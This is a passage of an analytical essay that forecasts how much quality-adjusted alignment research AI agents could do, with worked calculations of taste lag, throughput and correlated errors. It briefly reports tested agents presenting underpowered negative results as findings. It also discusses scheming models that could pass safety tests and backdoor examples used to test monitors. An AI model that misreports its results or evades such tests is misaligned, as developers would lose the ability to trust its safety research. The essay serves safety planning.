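| Pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | 7.5 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| Scalable oversight (using AI to help people supervise AI) | Safety | 3.9 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 1.5 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 1.4 |

The safety areas average 5.21 and the capabilities areas 6.45. Almost all of this difference comes from the feedback factor, without which the averages would be within 0.1 of each other. The scheming factor matters much less, and the author notes that removing it wouldn't change the conclusion.

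For someone estimating taste, the overall scores understate the difference between safety and capabilities research because they include compute limits. Those limits strongly favor safety research in this forecast, but they affect throughput, which a forecaster counts separately. The last column keeps only the two factors closest to taste, with their original weights. On those factors, safety areas average 4.0 and capabilities areas average 7.3, and every capabilities area scores higher than every safety area. This includes pre-training, which scores below three safety areas overall because it needs so much compute.

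None of these numbers measures a lag in months. The author spent about a week on the forecast, asks readers to take it lightly, and is quite uncertain about the weights and many of the ratings. The method also leaves out partial automation and how easily work can run in parallel. A sudden advance in AI could speed up every area at nearly the same time, and the order would then hardly matter.

A commenter argues that capabilities research will lose its quick metrics, because once an AI reliably does week-long tasks, testing whether a new version is better also takes a long time. Alignment researchers could never wait to see whether an AI takes over, so they already rely on shorter tests. Pre-training would be an exception, because prediction error remains a good quick measure. This is a serious objection, since the forecast depends heavily on feedback. But Chen and colleagues expect the tests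 for alignment failures to get longer as well, so the difference in feedback may shrink but not disappear.

### Which kinds of alignment research are most exposed

A single lag estimate for all of alignment research would leave out most of what these arguments imply. The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence so far, not measurements.

| Kind of work | Main obstacle for AI taste | Expected lag |
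|---|---|---|
| Training against known failures, including robustness training | Tests may not match behavior in real use | Small |
| Control and monitoring | Future models may attack in ways nobody has tested | Small to moderate |
| Interpretability | No direct score for whether an explanation is right | Moderate |
| Scalable oversight | Nobody knows the answers on the hardest questions | Moderate |
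| Theory | Choosing definitions and assumptions | Small for proofs, large for definitions |
| Forecasting the risks of future systems | Outcomes arrive too late or are too dangerous to observe | Large |
| Setting agendas and judging whether a system is safe | Human judgment may be systematically wrong | Large |

Robustness training, which makes a model resist attempts to trick it into misbehaving, has the best feedback because researchers can attack the model and count how often they succeed. Control work has similar feedback and benefits from quantity, as another comment on the January forecast points out. Hundreds of mediocre examples of an AI hiding a back door in code are useful for testing a monitor, but mediocre ideas about pre-training are of little use even by the hundred.

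In interpretability, researchers can change something inside a model and check whether its behavior changes as their explanation predicts. These tests give good feedback on individual claims, but they don't show whether the explanation leaves out the important part. AI taste may therefore keep up in designing experiments but lag in deciding what to explain.

A computer can check a proof but not whether the theorem is about the right thing. Proving theorems could therefore speed up enormously while choosing definitions still depends on a few people. The January forecast gives all of theory a single low score, which fits choosing definitions much better than proving theorems.

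Forecasting risks is the clearest example of conceptual research, though it might get better feedback than people assume. Chen and colleagues propose training a model on earlier generations of AI to predict which failures will appear in the next one. Developers could score those predictions within months. But this would teach the model about the kinds of failures that have already occurred, and the most important failures may have no precedent.

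### False assurance

A positive taste multiplier can lower the estimated value of bad research but can't make it negative. Alignment research, however, also informs decisions about whether to release a system, and it does harm if it wrongly reassures a developer who would otherwise have held a dangerous system back. Producing more studies can increase that harm, because together they are more convincing.

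This can happen without any intent to deceive on the AI's part. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested presented negative results from underpowered experiments as substantive findings. In most fields that wastes time, but in alignment a negative result is often good news, because it means the researchers looked for deception and found none. If a model deceives people in 1% of cases, an agent that checks 50 cases has a 61% chance of finding no deception.

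Correct studies can also add up to a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that all suggest a new model isn't scheming but share a hidden assumption. Suppose the developer initially puts the chance of scheming at 20%, and each reassuring result is half as likely if the model is scheming as if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,000. But if there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false, and a scheming model would then pass all ten tests as easily as an honest one, the chance of scheming is still about 5%. It stays there however many more papers agents write using the same assumption.

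Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions. Irving similarly worries that safety techniques could all fail at the same time for the same basic reasons.

One objection is that people will know AI research is unreliable and give it less weight. A lab might then learn no more from millions of AI-written papers than from thousands of human ones. The main harm would be lost productivity, which a low multiplier represents well. Reviewers will probably discount AI research this way if they keep finding obvious errors in it, but discounting protects them less against errors the papers share. In the example, a developer who counted the ten papers as only five would still put the chance of scheming at 0.8%, about a sixth of the correct figure.

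The harm from false assurance also depends on what the developer would have done without the research. False assurance changes little if the developer would have released the system anyway, but if the developer would have waited, the research caused the release. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate, separately from the multiplier, how likely the research is to lead the developer to release a dangerous system it would otherwise have held back.

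## Calculating quality-adjusted alignment labor

A forecast of quality-adjusted alignment labor should end in a number of team-years, where one team-year is what a named human team gets done in a year. The calculation takes six steps:

1. Fix the period and the reference team. For example, the period could be the 12 months from December 2026, and the team could be ten alignment researchers of median skill for a frontier lab, with the compute they have at the start and no AI help.
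2. Estimate the agents' experiment throughput relative to that team, after compute limits and losses from parallel work.
3. Estimate AI taste in capabilities research at the start of the period, and how quickly it doubles.
4. Apply the taste lag to get AI taste in alignment research.
5. Multiply throughput by taste at each point in the period, and add up the results.
6. Repeat the calculation with other plausible inputs.

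No published estimate of automated safety labor seems to do all of this. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* covers the right subject, but it predicts the order in which research areas will speed up, which can't be converted into team-years. People who evaluate training programs for human safety researchers have used a similar unit, a research year weighted by the researcher's ability, the relevance of the topic and how soon the work happens. The relevance weight roughly accounts for problem selection.

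*Pseudocode for the model*, a set of rough, undated notes for a takeoff simulation, defines taste differently. A team with taste *T* picks *T* experiments at random from a pool of 10,000 and runs the best of them. Under this definition, doubling taste doesn't double the value of the experiments. If their values follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale (an arbitrary spread, for illustration), the experiments run with a taste of 2 are on average 1.5 times as valuable as those run with a taste of 1, and a taste of 10 makes them 3.4 times as valuable. Anyone who borrows a taste figure should therefore check how it is defined before multiplying by it.

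### Estimating throughput

The number of agents overstates throughput, and so does the speedup on people's tasks, as Cunningham and colleagues note. One reason the number of agents overstates it is that parallel work loses value. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a factory with twice the inputs can always make twice as much of the same product, but a second copy of a research result is nearly worthless. More researchers help only if they can find different useful things to do, learn from each other's results and combine their work. In the AI Futures Model, 25 times as many coders raise throughput fivefold if compute doesn't limit them. If compute has a weight of 0.3 in the model's throughput formula, the same gain takes about 130 times as many coders, and with a weight of 0.7 it takes about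 29 million times as many.

The right weight depends on the kind of alignment research. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* warns that safety methods based on large training runs may be limited by compute rather than labor, and that their advocates will need support inside the company to get compute when demand is high. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* lists ease of parallelization as one of the ways research directions differ. A forecaster can account for these differences by estimating throughput separately for each area.

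A lab could also measure the loss from parallel work. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed time. For alignment, the problem could be one of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues gave their agents, because those failures already have scores.

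### A worked case

Suppose agents have 5 times the reference team's throughput for 12 months. Their taste in capabilities research starts at 1, equal to that of comparable human researchers, and doubles every *D* months. All these inputs are hypothetical, though the two values of *D* used below, 14 and 3 months, match TasteVal's trends before and after December 2025.

With no lag, agents do alignment research at a rate of 5 × 2^(*t*/*D*) team-years per year after *t* months. Over the whole year, this adds up to

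total = 5 × (*D*/12) × (2^(12/*D*) − 1) / ln 2

If taste doubles every 3 months, the total is 5 × 0.25 × 15 / 0.693, or about 27 team-years. If it doubles every 14 months, the total is 6.8 team-years. Averaging the rates at the start and end of the year would overstate the total, because most of the growth comes late. In the fast case, the rate rises from 5 to 80, which averages to 42.5, more than 50% above the true total.

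Now suppose that taste in alignment research trails taste in capabilities research by *L* months. Alignment taste at time *t* then equals capabilities taste at time *t* − *L*:

2^((*t* − *L*)/*D*) = 2^(−*L*/*D*) × 2^(*t*/*D*)

A lag of *L* months therefore multiplies taste, and the yearly total, by 2^(−*L*/*D*), where *D* is the doubling time of capabilities taste in months. With a lag of 6 months and a doubling time of 3 months, the factor is a quarter, which cuts the total from 27 to 6.8. With a doubling time of 14 months, the factor is 0.74, and the total falls from 6.8 to 5.1. The same lag reduces the total more in the fast case because capabilities taste doubles twice in six months, while in the slow case it completes less than half a doubling.

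| Doubling time | No lag | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | 135 | 40 | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 months | 27 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 1.7 |
| 5 months | 12.9 | 8.5 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 14 months | 6.8 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 3.8 |

The rows for 1.7 and 5 months use the ends of TasteVal's 95% interval for the recent doubling time. Across that interval, the total ranges from 13 to 135 team-years without a lag, but only from 5.6 to 11.7 with a 6-month lag, because faster growth also means that alignment taste starts the year further behind. With a 12-month lag, faster growth reduces the total, because alignment taste starts lower and still reaches 1 only at the end of the year.

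With a 6-month lag, agents in the fast case do only 1.4 of their 6.8 team-years in the first half of the year, while agents in the slow case do 2.2 of their 5.1. If a lab has to decide in June whether to release a system, faster growth in taste leaves it with less alignment research to go on.

### When the lag isn't a fixed number of months

The lag can also be calculated from the lag factor. If alignment taste is a fraction *r* of capabilities taste, the lag is *D* × log₂(1/*r*). Jaffe and Sherburn use the same conversion when they describe a 1.38-fold gain from extra thinking as 1.4 months of progress. At a doubling time of 14 months, the same gain would equal 6.5 months of progress.

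So a forecaster has to decide whether the gap is more likely to stay fixed in months or as a ratio. If alignment taste stays at half of capabilities taste, the total halves in both cases, to 13.5 and 3.4 team-years. TasteVal slightly supports a fixed ratio, since withholding the score reduced the multipliers of a strong model and a much weaker one by similar proportions. But that experiment changed the feedback and kept the field the same, and other causes of a lag may not produce a fixed ratio.

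Alignment taste could also grow more slowly than capabilities taste. If it starts at 0.25 and doubles every 6 months, while capabilities taste doubles every 3 months, agents do 2.7 team-years of alignment research instead of 6.8. No single lag describes this case, because alignment taste is 6 months behind capabilities taste at the start of the year and 12 months behind at the end.

The formula also assumes a constant doubling time throughout the lag. An 18-month lag from December 2026 reaches back to June 2025, before TasteVal's trend accelerated. Using a 3-month doubling time throughout gives a factor of 1/64. Using 3 months for the last year and 14 months for the half-year before it gives about 1/22, which triples the estimate.

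### Varying the inputs

Throughput and starting taste are easy to vary because doubling either one doubles the total. The doubling time and the lag need more care because they appear in exponents. If a forecaster gives equal chances to doubling times of 3 and 14 months, and independently to lags of 0 and 6 months, the four totals are 27, 6.8, 6.8 and 5.1, with an average of 11.4. Using the average doubling time of 8.5 months and the average lag of 3 months gives only 6.6. Calculating each case and reporting the spread is better than averaging the inputs, especially here, where the case with a 3-month doubling time and no lag provides more than half of the average total.

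An upper limit on taste is also worth trying, because in the fast case capabilities taste ends the year at 16, more than four times the 3.7 that the AI Futures Model assigns to the best researcher in a thousand. If taste stops growing at 3.7, the total with no lag drops from 27 to 15. With a 6-month lag, the total hardly changes, because alignment taste reaches the limit only in the last weeks of the year.

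Different areas of alignment need separate lags. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* predicts that AI will take over much of the technical work on evaluations and monitoring before it can help meaningfully with threat modeling, which is working out how future systems might cause harm. Suppose half the throughput goes to evaluations and monitoring with no lag, and half goes to threat modeling with a 12-month lag. At a doubling time of 3 months, the total is 14.4 team-years, about twice what the average lag of 6 months would give, but 94% of it is evaluations and monitoring. If making a system safe requires both kinds of work, the 0.8 team-years of threat modeling may matter more than the total.

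### Letting people choose some of the experiments

So far, agents have chosen every experiment. A lab whose researchers have better taste would let them choose as many as they can. If people with a taste of 1 choose for *h* units of throughput, and AI with taste *a* chooses for the rest of the total *X*, then

research effort = *h* + (*X* − *h*) × *a*

Suppose throughput is 5, AI taste is 0.5, and people have enough time to choose well for one unit. Research effort is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 team-years per year. It would be 5 if we assumed human taste throughout, or 2.5 if we assumed AI taste.

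| Units that people choose for | AI taste 0.1 | AI taste 0.5 | AI taste 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Human attention matters most when AI taste is poor. When people choose the research for one unit of throughput, total research effort nearly triples at an AI taste of 0.1 but rises by only 2% at 0.9. Human attention also matters less as throughput grows. With 50 units of throughput and an AI taste of 0.5, choosing the research for one unit raises total research effort only from 25 to 25.5.

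People also need time to check what the agents did. Suppose that reviewing a unit of AI-chosen work takes a tenth as long as choosing a unit of work themselves. With a throughput of 5, people can then choose only 0.56 units, and research effort falls from 3 to 2.8. With a throughput of 10, review leaves them no time to choose any work.

A lab might save its researchers time by having them pick experiments from AI-generated lists. If picking an experiment takes a quarter of the time of designing one, they can choose for four units instead of one, and research effort rises from 3 to 4.5 (ignoring review). This only works if the lists contain experiments as good as the ones the researchers would have designed.

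In the worked example with a 6-month lag, AI taste in alignment passes the human level halfway through the year, after which people should stop choosing. With a doubling time of 3 months, their choices add 0.23 team-years in the first six months. This is only 3% of the year's total, but 17% of what the lab gets done in that period.

### Common errors

Many measures of labor already include quality, so it is easy to count taste twice. If a throughput estimate would rise when the agents' ideas became twice as good, with their speed and compute unchanged, it already includes some taste. OpenAI's survey implies that agents made each person about 1.7 times as productive, and that figure already reflects quality. Multiplying it by a taste of 0.5 gives about 0.8, which would mean that agents made people less productive, the opposite of what respondents reported.

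A forecaster can check for mixed baselines by putting the reference team itself through the calculation, which should give exactly one team-year per year. If the forecaster measures throughput against median researchers but taste against TasteVal's best expert on each task, the median team comes out at about 0.7, because the best of three experts has around 1.4 times the median researcher's taste. Correcting this in the fast case with no lag raises the total from 27 to 38 team-years of median work. The milestones in Kokotajlo and Lifland also need conversion, since they are defined by comparing an AI coder's speed with that of the company's best coder, but the number of copies with the size of its whole research staff.

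A forecast that applies a capabilities multiplier to alignment assumes zero lag, often implicitly. One sign of this is an alignment estimate that cites no evidence from alignment research. In the worked case, this mistake inflates the total from 6.8 to 27 if taste doubles every 3 months, but only from 5.1 to 6.8 if it doubles every 14 months.

The agreement rates from Baig and colleagues come from alignment, but they can't be converted directly into a taste multiplier, because a lower rate of agreement doesn't imply any particular loss of progress. This applies both to dividing Fable 5's 60% by the researchers' 77%, which gives 0.78, and to first subtracting the 50% expected from guessing from both rates, which gives 0.37.

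Some forecasts treat a benchmark trend as a prediction. One sign of this is a doubling time given without conditions or an end date. If taste doubled every 3 months, it would be 256 times its starting level after two years. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that different tasks, budgets or baselines could change the doubling time. They add that it could shorten if labs start training directly for experimental taste, or lengthen if gains from tuning and adapting known methods run out.

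### When one rare insight matters

Team-years are a good measure when progress comes from many small improvements. They can mislead when a problem needs one particular idea. In that case it is better to estimate the chance of at least one success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose the reference team makes ten attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success. Its chance of at least one success in a year is 18%. With 27 team-years of work, the chance is over 99%. The lag reduces the labor to 6.8 team-years and the chance to about 74%, so it removes three quarters of the labor but only a quarter of the chance of success. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance, the lag reduces the chance of at least one success from 42% to 13%. That is a reduction of about 70%, nearly as much as it reduces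 the labor.

This also assumes that the agents are capable of having the idea. If there is a 40% chance that it is beyond them, the chance of success can't exceed 60%, no matter how many attempts they make. The lack of invented components in TasteVal is little help in estimating that chance, because if one experiment in 1,000 contained one, a sample of 1,600 would still have a 20% chance of containing none. At that rate, a lab that ran 5,000 such experiments would almost certainly get at least one, whereas it would get none if the true rate were zero.

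Someone also has to recognize the success. When checking is slow, the lab may have the right idea on file and not know it.

### When steps must happen in sequence

Suppose an alignment project takes four rounds, each with one month of design and coding followed by two months of training and testing. People need 12 months. Agents that do the design and coding instantly still need 8, because each round depends on the results of the one before. However many agents the lab adds, it can finish at most one and a half such projects back to back in a year, even if its labor comes to 27 team-years under the formula.

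Better taste can reduce the number of rounds, which extra agents can't do. If better choices cut four rounds to two, the project takes 4 months. Trammell likewise treats improving taste and adding researchers as separate ways for AI to accelerate research. Shorter experiments would also help. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, accept that training time will slow AI progress, but argue that more efficient algorithms could keep shortening training runs.

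For this kind of work, a forecaster can list the rounds, estimate how long each takes with agents, and see how many fit into the period. *Pseudocode for the model* similarly gives every experiment separate times for design, coding, running and analysis, and shortens all of them except the running time as AI improves.

A related problem arises when research requires tasks that AI can't do at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with two quantities, the amount of AI labor and the share of research tasks that AI can do. Under the paper's formula and its value for how easily tasks substitute for each other, having 100 times as much AI labor as human labor makes research 5.5 times as productive if AI can do half the tasks, and 68 times as productive if it can do 90%. With only twice as much AI labor as human labor, research is at most 3 times as productive,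 even if AI can do 90% of the tasks. If agents can do everything in an alignment project except define the question, the paper's model fits better than one that gives them a low average taste.

### When mistakes are correlated

Trammell thinks a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, because the Einsteins would all have had the same biases. Copies of one model have this problem today, but he expects developers could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

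If *n* agents each make an estimate, and their errors have a correlation of *c* with each other, the average is only as accurate as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

independent estimates. With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 9. Even a million agents wouldn't be worth more than 10. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 2.

The formula applies to judgments that a lab wants to average, such as how dangerous a new model is or which research direction looks best. When agents all judge the same question, a forecaster should count them as a handful of independent reviewers. The formula doesn't apply to separate tasks, where a forecaster should count agents at full value because 100 agents can still fix 100 different bugs.
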